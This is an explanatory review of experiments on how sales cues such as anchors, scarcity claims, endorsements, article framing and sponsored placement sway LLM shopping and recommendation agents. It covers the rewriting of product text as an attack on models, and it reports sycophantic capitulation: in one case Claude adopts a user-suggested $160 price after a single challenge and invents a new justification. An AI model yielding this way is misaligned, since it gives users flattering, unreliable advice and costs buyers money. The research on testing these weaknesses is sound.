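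In a negotiation, an anchor can change the price a buyer pays. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model sell a product to another. The buyer had a target price but could pay more if given a good reason. When the experimenters told the seller to open with an offer above its target, the two settled on higher prices. This may reflect a habit of compromise rather than the buyer valuing the product more, because two parties who meet halfway will settle higher whenever one starts higher.

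### Suggested prices in pricing advice

A large experiment on suggested prices tested models as advisers to a seller, not as buyers. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the launch price of a premium cotton T-shirt. The brief listed the unit cost ($12), the target profit margin and the price ranges of competing shirts. With no suggested price, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini recommended $56.97.

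The researchers then added one sentence attributing a suggested price to an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, another language model or an unnamed "previous analysis". They tested eight prices, from $10, which is below cost, to $1,000, and ran each combination 300 times.

Both models moved their recommendations towards plausible suggestions and gave less weight to implausible ones. When the suggestion was about 20% above the price the model usually recommended, Claude raised its recommendation by $6.41 on average, a little under half of the gap, and ChatGPT by $11.42, nearly all of it. At about 55% above, Claude's increase fell to $5.40, while ChatGPT's grew to $17.76. A suggestion of $1,000 moved Claude's recommendation by 48 cents and ChatGPT's by $5.55. A pure anchor would have kept shifting the recommendations however absurd it was, so Claude in particular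 seems to have treated the suggestion as advice to check against the brief.

Claude's recommended price also moved more when the suggestion came from a more credible source. A suggestion 20% above its usual price moved it by $8.46 when attributed to McKinsey and by $5.17 when attributed to an intern. For ChatGPT, the equivalent suggestion moved the price by about $11 regardless of the source. Anchoring doesn't explain why ChatGPT's average recommendation rose to $63 when an intern suggested $58, which was about what it recommended anyway. The comparison runs left out the sentence containing the suggestion, so part of the effect may come from mentioning a colleague's opinion rather than from the number.

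Timing made the largest difference. In a second design, the model first gave its own price. The user then replied, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?", and stated the suggested price and its source. If the model didn't adopt that price, up to four more messages repeated the suggestion more forcefully. The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the suggested price:

| Suggested price | Claude, suggested at the start | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | ChatGPT, suggested at the start | ChatGPT, after one challenge | ChatGPT, after up to five |
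|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| About 55% below usual | 3% | 84% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| About 20% below usual | 23% | 99.6% | 100% | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| About 20% above usual | 15% | 97.5% | 100% | 7% | 32% | 68% |
| About 55% above usual | 0.1% | 64% | 99% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 11% |
| $160 | 0% | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

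Claude usually gave up its answer after one challenge, while ChatGPT kept its answer much more often. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 for a shirt. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to that price and wrote a new justification that reclassified the shirt from "premium basics" to "luxury basics", although nothing about the shirt had changed.

Counting only exact matches overstates how much timing affected ChatGPT, which tends to choose a price just short of the suggested one. When a suggestion 20% above its usual price appeared at the start, only 7% of its answers matched exactly, but 85% came within $2. The late suggestion also expressed doubt, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of being challenged. Claude resisted $10 more than $160, which is less odd than Cohen and Hage-Youssef suggest when they call both prices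 indefensible, because $10 loses money on every shirt, while $160 is within the luxury range given in the brief.

These results apply only loosely to shopping. They all concern one T-shirt, and the suggestions come from the model's own user, whom it has some reason to please, whereas a crossed-out price comes from a seller whose interests differ from the buyer's. The timing result suggests an experiment closer to shopping, in which the agent chooses a kettle and the shop's own assistant then replies that the other kettle was $89 until yesterday.

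### Is "was $89" evidence?

An agent has some reason to take a former price seriously. If shoppers paid $89 for a kettle, they presumably thought it was worth that much, and it may well be better made than one that has always cost $49. A careful human buyer choosing between two different kettles at $49 might pick the reduced one for the same reason, but would want to know whether anyone ever paid $89 for it.

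The seller writes the label and gains from a high crossed-out price. *Nobody Believes Your Sale*, a post by the marketing agency Direct Agents, cites the consumer group Consumers' Checkbook, which tracked prices at 25 national chains each week from February to May 2025. Of those chains, 21 advertised "sale" prices more than half the time, and at 19 of the 21 the items were on sale roughly 76% of the time. If the kettle costs $49 in 76% of weeks and $89 in the rest, its average price over the year is under $59, so the label would be literally true but a poor guide to what the kettle normally costs.

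If the two kettles are identical, an agent has little reason to prefer the one with the crossed-out price. Both cost $49, so neither saves the buyer more money, and anything the agent could infer about quality from the $89 applies to both. It loses nothing by picking the marked kettle, but gains nothing either. The label becomes a risk when the marked kettle costs $55, or when the agent stops comparing because it believes it has found a bargain.

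An experiment could test whether agents make this distinction by letting them check the claim. Amazon now shows price histories for the past 30, 90 and 365 days on its product pages, according to Direct Agents. One group of agents could see a history in which the kettle sold for $89 until last week, and another a history in which it never cost more than $49. An agent that treats the label as evidence should favour the marked kettle less in the second group, or avoid it, because the history shows that the seller's claim is false. An agent that favours it just as strongly is responding to the number or to the look of a discount. *Preference Is Not Permission* includes two related conditions with very low prices. In one, the shop explains the price as a clearance. In the other, nobody explains it and the seller has no ratings. Because both the explanation and the seller differ, comparing these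 conditions can't show which of them an agent relies on.

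## Wording in product descriptions and review articles

Sales wording can be part of the text that describes a product, whereas a crossed-out price or a stock tag is separate from it. A seller can write in the description that a kettle is a favourite in thousands of kitchens, and a review site can introduce the same kettle as the obvious choice. In experiments on such wording, a model usually reads text about several products and recommends or ranks them without making a purchase.

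### Counting recommendations instead of purchases

A model picks one product when it makes a purchase, but it can recommend several in a list. Researchers studying recommendations may therefore count how often the model names a product at all (its *recommendation rate*) or record the product's rank in the list. These measures can make a cue look stronger or weaker than a count of purchases would.

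Suppose a model recommends three kettles out of ten equally good ones, each time choosing the best of those remaining. Without a cue, each kettle has a 10% chance of coming first and a 30% chance of making the list. If one kettle has a cue with a coefficient of 1 in the conditional logit, it comes first 23% of the time and makes the list 59% of the time. The cue therefore adds 13 percentage points to the kettle's chance of coming first and 29 to its chance of making the list.

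The same applies to a cue that makes the model less likely to choose a product. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, the stock tag lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's chance of choosing a product from 10% to 7.3%. An equally strong effect would lower the product's chance of being one of three recommendations from 30% to about 23%. A study of recommendations can therefore detect a negative effect that a study of purchases with the same number of trials might miss.

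Wording added to a description can also introduce factual claims. In one experiment, *Incumbent Advantage* adds claims of authority to skincare descriptions at three strengths. The mildest mentions input from dermatologists. The middle one adds a clinical trial with 120 participants, and the strongest names a Stanford laboratory, a journal article, an award and a 97% recommendation rate among dermatologists. A model that prefers the strongest version may be responding to its apparent evidence, as a careful human buyer might, rather than to its more aggressive tone.

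*A Cue's Hidden Price* separates cues that carry information from rewordings that leave the facts unchanged. A rewording might, for example, change a kettle's rating from 4.5 stars out of 5 to 9 out of 10, or "95% still work after three years" to "5% have failed after three years". If a model will pay more for one version, the difference must come from the presentation. The price equivalent of a popularity claim combines the value of the information with the effect of its presentation. The same is true of a stock warning, which also gives the reader a fact that the listing didn't otherwise contain.

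### Scarcity in rewritten descriptions

Scarcity wording in a description can make a model less likely to recommend a product. In *Bias Beware* (2025), Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues modified product descriptions to appeal to known human biases and measured how the recommendations of models of different sizes changed. Social proof, the suggestion that many other people like a product, consistently raised the product's recommendation rate and rank. To the researchers' surprise, scarcity and exclusivity wording made products less visible in the recommendations.

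Filandrianos and colleagues treat the rewriting as an attack that works without access to the model's internals. The altered text is hard to detect because it reads like an ordinary description. They call the models' behaviour highly unpredictable, and their results show that the method is also risky for sellers, who could lose recommendations by copying a familiar tactic from human marketing.

Availability may explain the negative effects. Scarcity and exclusivity both imply that some people who want the product won't get it. When a model recommends a kettle, the user may not buy it until later, and a kettle with three left in stock may have sold out by the evening. Ranking it lower could therefore be sensible. This risk is much smaller when an agent is about to put the kettle in a basket, as long as the shop still has one.

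The model might instead associate urgent wording with poor products or untrustworthy sellers because its training data included many complaints about sales pressure. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by adding "restocked every morning" to the warning. This should shrink the penalty if the cause is limited availability, but not if the cause is the association with sales pressure.

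### Comparison articles

Assistants that search the web often read about products on third-party sites. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces FramingBench, a test of how comparison articles affect a model's rankings. It covers 19 influence techniques from communication and advertising research, across 10 consumer domains and 7 models, for 1,330 combinations.

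The test relies on *invariance*, the principle that a ranking should stay the same if the products' specifications do. Suppose an article compares five kettles by capacity, power and price. The experimenter changes how the article presents one kettle but keeps those numbers the same, then asks the model to rank all five. If that kettle moves from fourth place to first, the framing has changed the ranking. In FramingBench, all seven models, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, changed their rankings in response to framing. With the strongest technique, models ranked the reframed product first in 76% of cases.

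A model that ranked products at random would put any given product first 20% of the time with five products and 10% of the time with ten, so 76% is a large effect. But that figure is for the most successful of 19 techniques, so the typical result is lower. The paper's conclusion that "the human persuasion playbook transfers reliably" to models is too broad if it rests on this figure alone. In *Bias Beware*, part of that playbook had the opposite effect.

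Invariance is also a demanding standard, because an article can contain information beyond the specifications. A reviewer who calls a kettle the best of five may have boiled water in all of them and noticed that one has a loose lid. It makes sense to rank that reviewer's favourite higher, just as the Wirecutter endorsement in the tests of Cherep and colleagues could count as evidence, but not if the maker paid for the verdict. A model that sees only the article may be unable to tell these cases apart, and FramingBench shows how much the answer depends on the article's honesty.

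An experiment can show that wording makes a model's answers worse, rather than just different, only if the correct answers are known. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) compares models' accuracy before and after adding biasing text. In a paper-reviewing task, adding a prestigious affiliation such as Google DeepMind or MIT reduced accuracy for every model, by as much as 32.5% for Gemini-3-pro. The affiliations therefore led models away from some correct answers, rather than only settling ties. In the shopping task, text that appealed to authority, marketing or popularity also significantly affected the models' reliability.

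### Asking for specific qualities

Standard defences against hidden commands and other attacks did little to protect the models in FramingBench. This is unsurprising, since an article that praises a kettle contains no command for a filter to find. The paper proposes two alternatives that worked better. Software can remove the persuasive framing from the article before the model reads it, or the user can state the ranking criteria.

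If the software cleans every article down to a table of specifications, it also removes the comment about the loose lid, which may be the most useful sentence in the review. Users can avoid this loss by stating their criteria, an approach that fits the earlier finding that agents mostly ignore endorsements once they know that the user distrusts experts. If a user asks for a kettle that holds at least 1.7 litres and costs under $50, flattering adjectives can do little to influence the choice.

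A vague criterion can make matters worse, however. For Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026), the tester sent nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopping for Christmas presents. Each shelf had ten listings, and in about half of the trips one was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of everyone else's. Among the scented candles, the fake cost $6 and the real ones $24 to $40. Every request included a budget, but the rest of the wording varied:

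| What the user asked for | Trips in which the agent bought the fake |
|---|---|
| No preference | 19% |
| The very best | 40% |
| The best value | 53% |

"Best value" points the agent to price and rating, and the fake listing had a false rating and an implausibly low price. Stating criteria therefore protects a buyer from persuasive adjectives but not from false numbers. Across the nine models, the rate of buying the fake ranged from zero in 360 trips for Claude Opus to 60% of trips for Claude Haiku.

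In 315 trips, an agent wrote that a deal looked suspicious, but in 137 of them it still bought the fake. The agents could have asked the user a question before buying, and did so in 10 of the 315 trips, each time about the size of a pair of slippers.

When the tester removed the fake listings, ratings decided most purchases. Of 2,915 purchases, 78% were of the listing with 4.9 stars, 16% of the one with a lower price and 4% of the one offering a full refund. The agents bought the listing with an award only 25 times and the one with a crossed-out price once. Had they chosen at random, they would have bought each listing roughly 300 times. The award had to compete with a visibly higher rating, which may explain why it had so little effect here when the right framing usually put a product first in FramingBench. Ratings also generally outweighed cues in the tests of Cherep and colleagues. The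 result provides little evidence of how an award for one of two kettles would affect the choice if both had 4.9 stars.

### Repeated questions to live assistants

In all these experiments, the researcher decides what the model reads, but people who ask ChatGPT or Gemini for advice get answers based on whatever the service finds at that moment. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited both chatbots and the AI Overviews that appear above some Google search results (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). They took 117 product questions that people had typed to chatbots, kept the original spelling, and submitted each question three times, usually about two hours apart. Each chatbot request used a new browser profile without a login, so earlier conversations couldn't influence the answer.

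The researchers compared two answers by their *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of products that appear in both answers divided by the number of different products in the two combined. If two answers each recommend five kettles and have two in common, there are eight different kettles in total, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25.

| Service | Average overlap between repeats | Shared products this implies for two lists of five | Answers with a first-person preference | Answers calling a product "best" |
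|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | 1.5 | 79% | 73% |
| Gemini | 0.287 | 2.2 | 7% | 43% |
| AI Overviews | 0.421 | 3.0 | 2% | 48% |

Two ChatGPT answers to the same question overlapped about as little as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview did. The true overlaps are somewhat higher than measured, because the count treats two versions of a product's name as different products. The AI Overviews figures cover only the 134 of 351 searches for which the researchers could recover an overview.

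ChatGPT was the least consistent of the three services and the most likely to present its answer as a personal choice. A user who asks once and reads "my pick" cannot tell that another request might produce a different one. In 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the service, a service's three answers to the same question also differed in whether they called any product "best".

The sources also varied. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared 26% of the websites they displayed, on average, and ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4%. Editorial and product-review sites made up 57% of the websites displayed by ChatGPT and 45% of those displayed by Gemini, in a classification the researchers consider exploratory. These shares give some support to FramingBench's focus on comparison articles. The share was only 25% for AI Overviews, where the most common websites were Reddit and YouTube.

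### Why an audit can't identify the cue

Suppose ChatGPT recommends a kettle and displays an article that calls it a best-seller. The claim may have influenced the recommendation, but so may the kettle's price, a different article or something the model learned in training. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same answer process without the claim, which the service doesn't allow. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about which sources contributed to a recommendation.

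The displayed sources may also be only a small part of what a service read. OpenAI's API, which software developers use to access its models, lists both the pages a search returned and those the answer cited. A search returned about 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three. A best-seller claim on an uncited page could have affected the recommendation without the page appearing among the sources.

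The API gives researchers more control, but it may not behave like the public service. When the researchers sent the same question to the ChatGPT website and the API within a fraction of a second, the two shared only 12% of their displayed websites on average. For Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. The models may also have differed, since ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out users which model wrote the answer. A cue effect measured through the API may therefore not apply to the answers most shoppers see.

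A seller might test a sales cue by adding "only 3 left" to a kettle's product page and comparing an assistant's recommendations before and after. If the assistant recommended the kettle in half of its answers before the change, the seller would need about 200 answers before and 200 after for a 10-point difference to equal two standard errors. Even then, the seller couldn't tell whether the new wording caused the difference, because in the meantime a rival could have cut its price, a review site could have published a new article, or the provider could have updated the model. The seller also wouldn't know whether the assistant had read the changed page.

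An experiment is cleaner when every run uses the same saved text. For Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* (2026), the tester searched Shopify's catalogue once for "coffee beans", saved the first 20 results and gave that list to three Claude models 50 times each. Opus 5 picked the same medium roast 48 times. Much of the variation in live services may therefore come from changing search results rather than randomness in the model. The comparison with live services is rough, because repeating one pick is easier than repeating a whole list of recommendations, and the models were different.

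With the saved list, choices also differed between models even though the wording stayed the same. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured a dark roast, the one with the most reviews. Opus 5 explained that a medium roast was the safest choice for someone with no stated preference. Across six searches, the three models never all agreed. When two assistants recommend different coffees, the cause could therefore be the model, though an auditor might suspect that a sales message had influenced one of them.

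### Why the findings on scarcity differ

Results differ most on whether scarcity claims help or hurt a product. They reduced recommendations in *Bias Beware* and never significantly helped a product in the tests of Allouah and colleagues, but they often helped in choices between two matched products. Popularity claims and endorsements helped more often, though the size of their effect varied widely.

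The clearest evidence suggests that a cue's effect depends on the model. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, the same stock warning on the same headphones made GPT-4o more likely to choose them and Claude Sonnet less likely. Two studies that each tested a few models could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both were done correctly.

Wording probably matters too, because stock counts, deadlines and "limited edition" labels suggest different things about a product. In the shopping task of *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, the marketing text "Flash Sale ends soon" produced "a clear split". The text combines a deadline with the promise of a lower price, so the price could make one model more likely to choose the product while the pressure to buy quickly makes another less likely to.

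The evidence that the task matters is weaker. Models may avoid recommending scarce products partly because the user may come too late to buy them. That concern should disappear in purchases, so it can't easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash still avoided the stock tag when Allouah and colleagues had agents choose a product to buy.

An experiment could compare all three explanations by giving several models the same kettles and warnings under two requests, "put one in the basket" and "recommend three". If the task is the cause, the same model should favour the scarce kettle under one request and avoid it under the other. The experimenter would have to compare logit coefficients instead of raw rates.

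## Cues attached to the worse product

If two kettles are equally good, the buyer loses nothing when an agent picks the one labelled "best seller". But if the kettles are otherwise identical and the labelled one costs $42 while the other costs $40, picking it is a mistake that loses the buyer $2. The labelled kettle is then a *dominated* option, meaning it is worse in at least one respect and better in none. Because the kettles have the same features, a preference such as steel over plastic can't explain the purchase.

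Agents sometimes buy the more expensive of two identical products even without a cue, so the cue's effect is the increase in mistakes when it appears. A cue that decides many close choices can still cause few extra mistakes when one product is much better. In the conditional logit, the invented cue with a coefficient of 0.7 raises a kettle's share from 50% to 67% against an equal rival, but only from 0.7% to 1.3% against a rival that leads by a score of 5. The cue adds the same amount to the kettle's score in both tests, yet the agent would seem easy to influence in the first and unaffected in the second.

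### A trial with lotteries

Bursztyn and colleagues designed their registered trial, *Agentic Marketing: Ads for Whom?*, around dominated options, which are strictly worse than an alternative. They use lotteries, small gambles with stated prizes and odds, because these make it easy to create such options. For example, a 50% chance of $1.50 is strictly worse than a 50% chance of $2.

The plan was to recruit 200 people in the United States. Each would see ten pairs of lotteries twice, once in neutral formatting and once with a marketing technique applied to the worse lottery, for a total of 4,000 choices. Participants would receive $3 plus the outcome of one lottery they chose, worth up to $2.60, so they would have a reason to choose carefully. AI models would see the same pairs, but the registration doesn't name the models.

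The five techniques are making the worse lottery more salient, highlighting it, preselecting it, obstructing information, and *confirmshaming* (wording a refusal so that it feels embarrassing). Each technique appears on two of a person's ten pairs, which gives 400 human choices per technique. If people picked the worse lottery in 10% of those, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for repeated choices by the same person. The main analysis tests whether the techniques increase mistakes more in people than in AI models.

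Bursztyn and colleagues scheduled the trial for 1 to 15 May 2026. Imas's claim that most marketing techniques fail on agents was circulating by 16 May and probably refers to this trial. His preview gives no figures, and the registration lists neither results nor a paper, so there are no published numbers to show how often agents chose the worse lottery or whether any technique worked.

Unlike a product, a lottery is also completely described by its prizes and odds, so a badge can't reveal anything more about its quality. A kettle's listing leaves out details such as how long the switch will last, and a "best seller" label might be weak evidence about that. If agents treat cues mainly as evidence, they could ignore every badge on a lottery and still follow badges in a shop. The trial can test whether marketing makes an agent choose a lottery that simple arithmetic shows is worse, but that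 is a narrower question than whether firms' sales techniques work on agents, especially as the trial includes no stock warnings or former prices.

### The Harvard Business Review study

Sabbah and Acar tested eight promotional devices on products. According to the abstract of their Harvard Business Review article (2026), only ratings consistently influenced agents much as they influence human buyers. They also write in the abstract that advanced agents may penalise overt marketing rather than ignore it, and they advise sellers to treat each model as a separate market segment.

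Martech Futurist's *Marketing’s persuasion and measurement systems were built for humans* (2026) reports that the simulated shopping covered four product categories, and Agile Brand Guide puts the total at more than 16,000 purchase decisions. If Sabbah and Acar spread 16,000 decisions evenly over eight devices, four models and four categories, each combination had about 125, too few to distinguish a small effect from chance. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. It also doesn't specify whether the promoted product was better than, equal to or worse than its rivals, so when a device failed, agents may have ignored it or real differences between the products may have outweighed it.

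In *New research*, a post for the review-software company Bazaarvoice, Palaparti (2026) names GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the four models. Cherep and colleagues found large cue effects in fully matched pairs for models with the same three names. The choice of models is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict between "hypersensitive" agents and "largely ineffective" marketing. The choice of cues is a better explanation, because the endorsements that worked best in those matched pairs are quite different from countdowns and crossed-out prices.

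Palaparti writes that AI "parsed right past" the promotions and bought the product with the most credible reviews. This claim goes further than the abstract, which reports some negative and some inconsistent effects. Bazaarvoice also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that reviews matter most.

### One better listing among eight

Allouah and colleagues tested whether agents could avoid worse products when no cue was present. They showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or rated 0.1 stars higher. The agents were asked for a good product, with no mention of price or ratings. The table shows how often each model chose one of the seven worse listings. An agent choosing at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

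| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

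Newer models were much better at finding the lower price, but they improved less steadily at finding the better rating. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never missed a 1% discount, but it missed the better rating in 28.7% of trials, compared with 6.7% for its predecessor. The stakes are small in both cases. For example, a 1% discount on a $40 kettle saves 40 cents.

Allouah and colleagues also gave all eight listings random prices and conclude that spreading prices out reduced errors. This is true of some older models but not of Claude Sonnet 4. Its failure rate rose from 0.5% with a single 1% discount to 8.3% when prices had a standard deviation of 30 cents. With eight such prices, the cheapest listing is on average only about 17 cents cheaper than the next. When the standard deviation was 20% of the average price, Claude Sonnet 4 still missed the cheapest listing in 4.3% of trials and GPT-4.1 in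 0.8%.

When explaining why they chose the worse product, models sometimes treated the listings as identical. In other cases, they recognised the better listing but chose another without giving a reason, or gave a poor reason, such as preferring the "standard price", suspecting a display error, or judging the difference too small to matter. An agent that dismisses a real difference treats the products as equal, so position or a label can then decide its choice.

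The successes also help explain the large cue effects in matched pairs. A trivial difference can decide nearly every choice when it is the only difference on the page. When one of eight otherwise identical listings was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 chose it 91% of the time. Its price coefficient from the pages where everything varied predicts 13%, barely more than chance.

Cues gained influence in a similar way in experiments by Cherep and colleagues, whose summary on the MIT Media Lab website describes the models as following "brittle simple heuristics". When products cost the same, a model can't apply a rule such as "take the cheaper one", so "take the recommended one" can decide nearly every choice.

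### Shops that promote the wrong product

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had agents search for products and buy them in simulated marketplaces that promoted inferior choices. Each request sets firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and asks for the best on one or more qualities, such as weight and battery life. Exactly one product meets all the requirements and is best on every requested quality. The marketplace promotes a random set of other products. Its claims are always true, so a laptop with a low-stock message really is low in stock.

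The researchers tried eight techniques separately on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, set to low reasoning effort. For each row of the table, the agent made 60 purchases:

| What the shop did for the promoted products | Purchases of the best product |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Showed low-stock and popularity messages | 59 |
| Added badges and made reviews more prominent | 58 |
| Made other choices take more steps | 57 |
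| Showed discounts and reference prices | 56 |
| Preselected add-ons or upgrades | 54 |
| Showed the full price only on the product page | 50 |
| Ranked them first | 45 |
| Gave them sponsored slots near the top | 38 |
| Used all eight techniques | 31 |

Li and colleagues conclude that every technique does harm on its own, but their evidence is too weak to show this for the first four. Each row has 60 purchases, so a difference of four or fewer could easily be chance. The result for low-stock and popularity messages is consistent with no effect, but also with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

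This is good evidence that a current model can resist such messages when one product is clearly better. However, the request also specifies exactly how to judge the products. In the experiments of Cherep and colleagues, a single sentence about the user's priorities removed most of a cue's influence. The CAVEAT results don't show how much of the protection comes from the clear request and how much from the clear difference between products. A shopper who asks only for "a good laptop" may have less of both kinds of protection.

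Placement harmed the agent's choices far more, largely because it affected which products the agent compared. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. The agent then viewed it in all 60 trips, up from 45, and bought it 48 times, up from none. They infer that prominence changes how an agent treats a product after seeing it. But the agent may also have stopped at an acceptable product before finding the best one.

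Stopping the search early was decisive in a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of trips without any promotion. With all eight techniques in use, it failed in all 50 trips and never went past the first page. Written advice to search broadly and check the decision before buying raised its success rate to only 13.3%. Giving the agent a tool for justifying that its search was complete raised the rate to 66.7%, and adding a fixed record of the user's request raised it to 80%. These last three rates come from just 15 trips each, but the gap between the advice and the tool is large.

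Showing the full price late also made worse products look better than they were. The search results showed the true price of a basic version, but the version that met the user's requirements cost more, and its price appeared only on the product page. The better product met those requirements for less, but an agent could learn this only by opening the right page and remembering the price. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model in the same family, bought the product with the delayed price in 35 of 60 trips.

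### Do cues only decide ties?

Many of these findings could be explained if cues affect choice when products are about equally good, but not when one is clearly better. This fits GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to low-stock messages, and it fits the way cue effects grew as Cherep and colleagues matched products more closely. It also fits Shulman's pencil results, where no cue had a significant effect once the pencil with the cue cost at least 50 cents more.

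A sales cue can outweigh a price difference that the model detects. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, GPT-4o almost never paid 10% more for an otherwise identical product when there was no cue, so it could clearly tell the prices apart. Yet it accepted a premium of about 13% for a product with a best-seller claim.

The shop's own recommendation had an even stronger effect on the eight-product results pages of Allouah and colleagues, where the "Overall Pick" tag offset a price increase of 65% for GPT-4.1, 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Based on GPT-4.1's coefficients, a $66 kettle with the tag is about as attractive to the model as the same kettle at $40 without it, although the cheaper one is the better buy.

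Changing a product's title can also shift choices among products that differ in price and rating. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one randomly selected product in each category, using only the product's real features. They then reran the same 200 shuffled pages. The retitled products' market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 for GPT-4.1.

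Most of the rewrites had no significant effect, but gains were large in a quarter of the model and category combinations. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front. This is weaker evidence against the proposal, because the agent already chose some of these products occasionally, and they may have ranked close to its favourites. The new titles also made useful facts easier to find, whereas a stock warning adds pressure.

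The proposal would be more accurate if it compared the strength of the cue with the size of the difference the agent has noticed. Almost any visible price gap should outweigh a stock warning worth 2% of the price to GPT-4o, while a strong endorsement can outweigh a large gap. Placement needs a separate explanation, because no difference, however large, can influence an agent that never opens the better listing.

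A direct test would put the "Overall Pick" tag on one of the seven more expensive listings in the 1% discount experiment. GPT-4.1's coefficients predict that it would choose the tagged listing about twice as often as the cheaper one. But that prediction may be wrong, because the same coefficients predict that GPT-4.1 would seldom choose the discounted listing when no listing has a tag, and it did so 91% of the time. If it still chose the tagged listing, it would be paying more for a visibly identical product.

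## What a consistent preference between equivalent products means

Paying more for an identical kettle is a mistake. When two kettles cost the same, it is less clear what an agent does wrong by picking one of them 95 times in 100. The case for calling it biased usually runs like this:

1. The two kettles are equivalent.
2. A rational buyer is indifferent between equivalent products.
3. An indifferent buyer picks each of them about half of the time.
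4. The agent picks one of them 95% of the time.
5. So the agent is biased.

A careful experiment can establish the 95% figure. The doubtful steps are the claims that the kettles are equivalent and that indifference leads to an even split.

### When a cue makes the offers unequal

Matched kettles already differ in material and design, and a sales cue can add another difference. Suppose a buyer expects 10 in 100 kettles to fail within a year, but only 9 in 100 best sellers. Given two matched kettles at $40 and no other reason to prefer either, a rational buyer would pick the one labelled "best seller" every time because it is slightly less likely to fail, so even a 100% choice rate would not be evidence of bias.

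A stock warning can be evidence in either direction, since it suggests both demand and a risk that the order will fail.

This defence doesn't work for duplicates because, as with a crossed-out price, anything the label reveals is true of both copies. Position can be informative in real shops, where the top place often goes to products that sell well or fit the search. Shuffling the listings in an experiment seems to remove that information, but the agent can't tell that an experimenter has shuffled the page.

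### Indifference without a coin toss

A shopper who is indifferent between identical products may still take one more often than the other. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, in which a person acts on a preference, from *picking*, in which there is no preference to act on. Their standard example of picking is taking an item from a supermarket shelf. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, separates picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. A shopper who takes the nearest of twenty identical soup cans has picked one without a lottery, and will probably take the nearest one next week as well.

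*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) studies a buyer who sees the options in a fixed order. It shows that a buyer who satisfies two axioms close to the usual ones for rational choice finds the best options on the list and takes either the first or the last of them. A buyer who takes the first would always pick the first of two identical kettles, but would still pick a better kettle anywhere on the list. The position effect would be as large as possible without making the buyer worse off.

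When an agent chooses between matched kettles, splitting its choices evenly can be worse than always picking the same one. *Randomization vs. Selection* distinguishes indifference, where a buyer judges two options equally valuable, from *noncomparability*, where the buyer has no judgement about their relative value. Suppose a buyer can't rank a $40 steel kettle against a plastic one, and still can't when the steel one costs $41. With the $40 steel kettle in the basket, the buyer is offered the plastic one in exchange, tosses a coin and accepts. The shop then offers the steel kettle again at $41, and the buyer tosses a coin and accepts again, ending up with the original kettle for $1 more. Deliberately sticking with one option prevents such losses, so an agent that always picks steel may be better protected.

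### Consistency and strength

A choice rate of 95% shows that a preference is consistent, but the preference may still be weak. The price equivalent measures its strength. The next table shows two invented agents choosing between identical $40 kettles, one of them labelled "best seller". Each trial raises the price of the labelled kettle by the amount shown, with the display order balanced across trials.

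| Extra price of the labelled kettle | Agent strict about price | Agent lax about price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 1 cent | 50% | 95% |
| 2 cents | 5% | 95% |
| $1 | 0% | 94% |
| $10 | 0% | 81% |
| $20 | 0% | 50% |
| $40 | 0% | 5% |

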